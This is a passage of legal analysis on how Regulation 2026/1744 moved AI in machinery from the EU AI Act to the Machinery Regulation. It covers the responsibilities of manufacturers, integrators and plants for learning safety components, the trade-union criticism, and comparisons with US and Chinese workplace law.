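Machinery also used to come under the AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024. The Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI, which includes certain safety components of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, so these requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

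The new law lists the AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect:

| AI Act provision | Subject | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Article 17 | Quality management in the company that supplies the AI | Yes |
| Article 19 | The supplier's duty to keep logs | Yes |
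| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Yes |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| Article 25(4) | Agreements that oblige suppliers of AI parts to share information | No |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers, the organisations that use the AI | No |
| Article 43(4) | Learning that the supplier planned in advance | No |

Article 26 would have required factories that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it. The Commission cannot easily add these duties, because its new power covers only the part of the Machinery Regulation that governs how manufacturers design and build machines.

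Workers keep some protection under the EU's general workplace safety directive of 1989, which requires employers to assess risks and consult workers about how new technology affects their safety. But the directive has no rule on AI logs and doesn't require employers to assign anyone to oversee the AI. Section 2 of the AI Act will still lead to machines that a person can oversee, though whether a plant assigns a trained person to do so will depend on national workplace law.

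The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of Article 43(4) of the AI Act, under which changes by a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the supplier determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This omission matters less than it seems to, because the Regulation's definition of substantial modification already exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The definition doesn't specify where the plan has to be written down, although the risk assessment has to cover it.

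The law is less clear on type examination, a standard EU procedure in which a notified body approves a specimen of the product and the manufacturer must report later changes that may affect its conformity. If a detector keeps learning in use, it is unclear whether the manufacturer must report every update or only those that take the detector outside the range the notified body approved. Only the second rule is workable, and the delegated acts would be a good place to state it.

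Regulation 2026/1744 also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI that has no safety role and is used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control. But it covers any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the supplier intended it for.

The dispute between the two readings of "self-evolving" affects which rules apply as well as who checks compliance. The AI Act classes an AI safety component as high-risk only if the product law requires an independent assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector that a robot manufacturer builds in would often need no such assessment, so it would not be high-risk and the requirements due in 2028 would not cover it.

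### A distillation column, a detector and a line

Suppose a European plant installs an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi on an existing distillation column. The controller writes set points to save steam, while the interlocks and the separate safety system stay unchanged. The company running the plant is mainly responsible, as both employer and operator of the process. Adding the controller is probably not a substantial modification, since it requires no new protective devices. The supplier is responsible for defects in its software.

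Whether this AI is a safety component depends on what its failure could do. If the AI opens the steam valve fully, nobody is in danger as long as the safety system shuts the column down in time, but without that system the error might be disastrous. The definition does not specify whether to judge the failure with the other safeguards working. Counting them seems the better reading, because otherwise almost any controller of a hazardous process would be a safety component and the exclusion for optimisation would mean very little. But the safeguards should count only if they are independent, for the reasons the attack on the Saudi plant showed.

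The column's pumps are machinery, but the column itself may be pressure equipment, which has its own EU directive. Regulation 2026/1744 left that directive among those whose products the AI Act's rules cover directly. If an AI became a safety component of pressure equipment that needs independent assessment, the AI Act would apply in full from August 2028, including the plant's duties as a deployer. The same company could then have more duties for the AI on its column than for the AI on its packing robot.

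A learned detector that stops a robot performs a safety function. If a specialist company sells the detector separately, that company is its manufacturer and must get it assessed. The integrator who builds the robot cell is the cell's manufacturer and must show that the detector suits the cell, for example that the robot stops before a person can reach it. The integrator does not need a second independent assessment just because the cell contains a detector that has already passed one. The plant must use and maintain the cell as instructed.

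Suppose the plant retrains the detector on its own images, and the new version misses people in dark overalls. If the manufacturer let any customer do this without checks, it has probably broken the rule against dangerous changes to settings. If the plant bypassed a lock to retrain the detector, the plant is responsible for the change. The plant may also legally become the detector's manufacturer, but only if the new risk requires extra protective devices. It could argue that it needs only to reload the old version, not add devices. That argument is reasonable the day after the mistake, but much weaker if the plant wants to keep using the new version.

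In law, a production line whose machines are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole is itself a machine. The integrator who supplies the line is its manufacturer. If the plant buys modules and joins them itself, the plant is the manufacturer, but each module's supplier remains responsible for that module. Whoever is responsible for a line that rearranges itself must assess the layouts its software may choose.

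A layout inside that set is a planned change, so nobody becomes a new manufacturer. A layout outside it should not be possible, because the software has to keep the line within its defined task and space. If one occurs anyway, either the integrator failed to limit the software or somebody at the plant removed the limit. It is still unclear who is responsible when software makes a substantial modification, because the Regulation assigns the modification to the "natural or legal person" who carries it out, and software is neither. The most likely candidate is the company that controls the planning software, usually the plant but possibly a supplier that updates it remotely.

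Treating the line as one machine also helps when a change to one station affects another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk and another uses the scores to set its alarms. A planned update improves the scores, and the alarms get worse, although nobody has changed them. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear under the AI Act who should have caught the problem. On a production line, a planned update to a clamp station could upset the drill station in the same way. But the line's manufacturer must cover interactions between stations in its risk assessment, so it is at least clear who should have checked for the problem.

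### One rulebook, or a gap until 2028

The official reason for the move is that a manufacturer of AI-enabled machinery would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws. In the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744, lawmakers argue that the machinery sector is specific enough to need its own approach, and that protection should stay consistent with the AI Act. About 98 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and these can least afford the legal costs of complying with both laws. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on the delegated acts.

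For products that remain under the AI Act, the AI requirements become part of the product law's own procedure, which the manufacturer already follows, so the argument about two assessments is weaker than it sounds. A single law does save manufacturers from working with two sets of definitions and standards, and notified bodies from proving their competence under both laws.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), in an article for Social Europe, blames the change on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. It objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Act's safeguards will be carried over into the Machinery Regulation. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI is meant to brake for pedestrians. The AI fails to recognise a colleague, the driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors,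 the training data or the model was at fault.

Parts of this objection are overstated. From January, the Machinery Regulation will require independent assessment, limits on learning and a year of decision data for self-evolving safety systems, although the article describes it as having no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The forklift's missing record would probably break those rules if its braking system counts as self-evolving. If the system uses a frozen model and the narrow reading prevails, the union's example is still valid.

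The gap is also shorter than the article's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests. The same Regulation postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date by which the delegated acts must apply. Workers therefore wait a year longer than originally planned, and would have done so even if machinery had stayed in the AI Act.

Machinery workers have lost certainty. The AI Act's requirements would have taken effect in 2028 without any further decision, but the delegated acts still have to be drafted and adopted, and Parliament or the Council could block them. If the Commission misses its deadline, the missing rules will not take effect automatically. In the meantime, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, although those requirements do not exist yet. The ETUC therefore argues that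 standards can explain a legal duty but cannot create one. An early draft of the delegated acts would answer most of this objection. It would also help manufacturers, since a machine they design now may still be on sale in 2028.

### The United States and China

In the United States, the employer carries most of the responsibility. No general federal law requires a manufacturer to have a machine's safety functions independently assessed before sale. OSHA's rules require employers to guard their machines and protect workers from recognised serious hazards, whoever changed the machine, so whether a modification is substantial matters much less. Manufacturers mainly face product liability claims under state law, in which they often argue that the customer altered the machine.

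OSHA's process safety rule also requires plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, except like-for-like replacements. The rule would normally cover a site with more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of butadiene, so the plant would have to consider the safety effects of a learned controller before switching it on. The EU has a similar rule for major-hazard sites. In both places, the column may get closer scrutiny under chemical safety rules than under rules for products containing AI.

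China also puts much of the duty on the company that runs the equipment. Its Work Safety Law requires businesses that adopt new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train their workers. A stricter law for pressure vessels requires licences for manufacturers and official inspection of manufacture and modification. This law would cover the column's vessel, though perhaps not a new controller that leaves the vessel untouched. China's 2023 rules on generative AI concern services offered to the public, so they would not normally apply to a controller inside a factory.

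General workplace safety law in the United States and China has no separate category for self-evolving safety components. A company that sells the same learning detector in all three markets may therefore legally need an independent assessment only in the EU, although a cautious American or Chinese customer might ask for one anyway.
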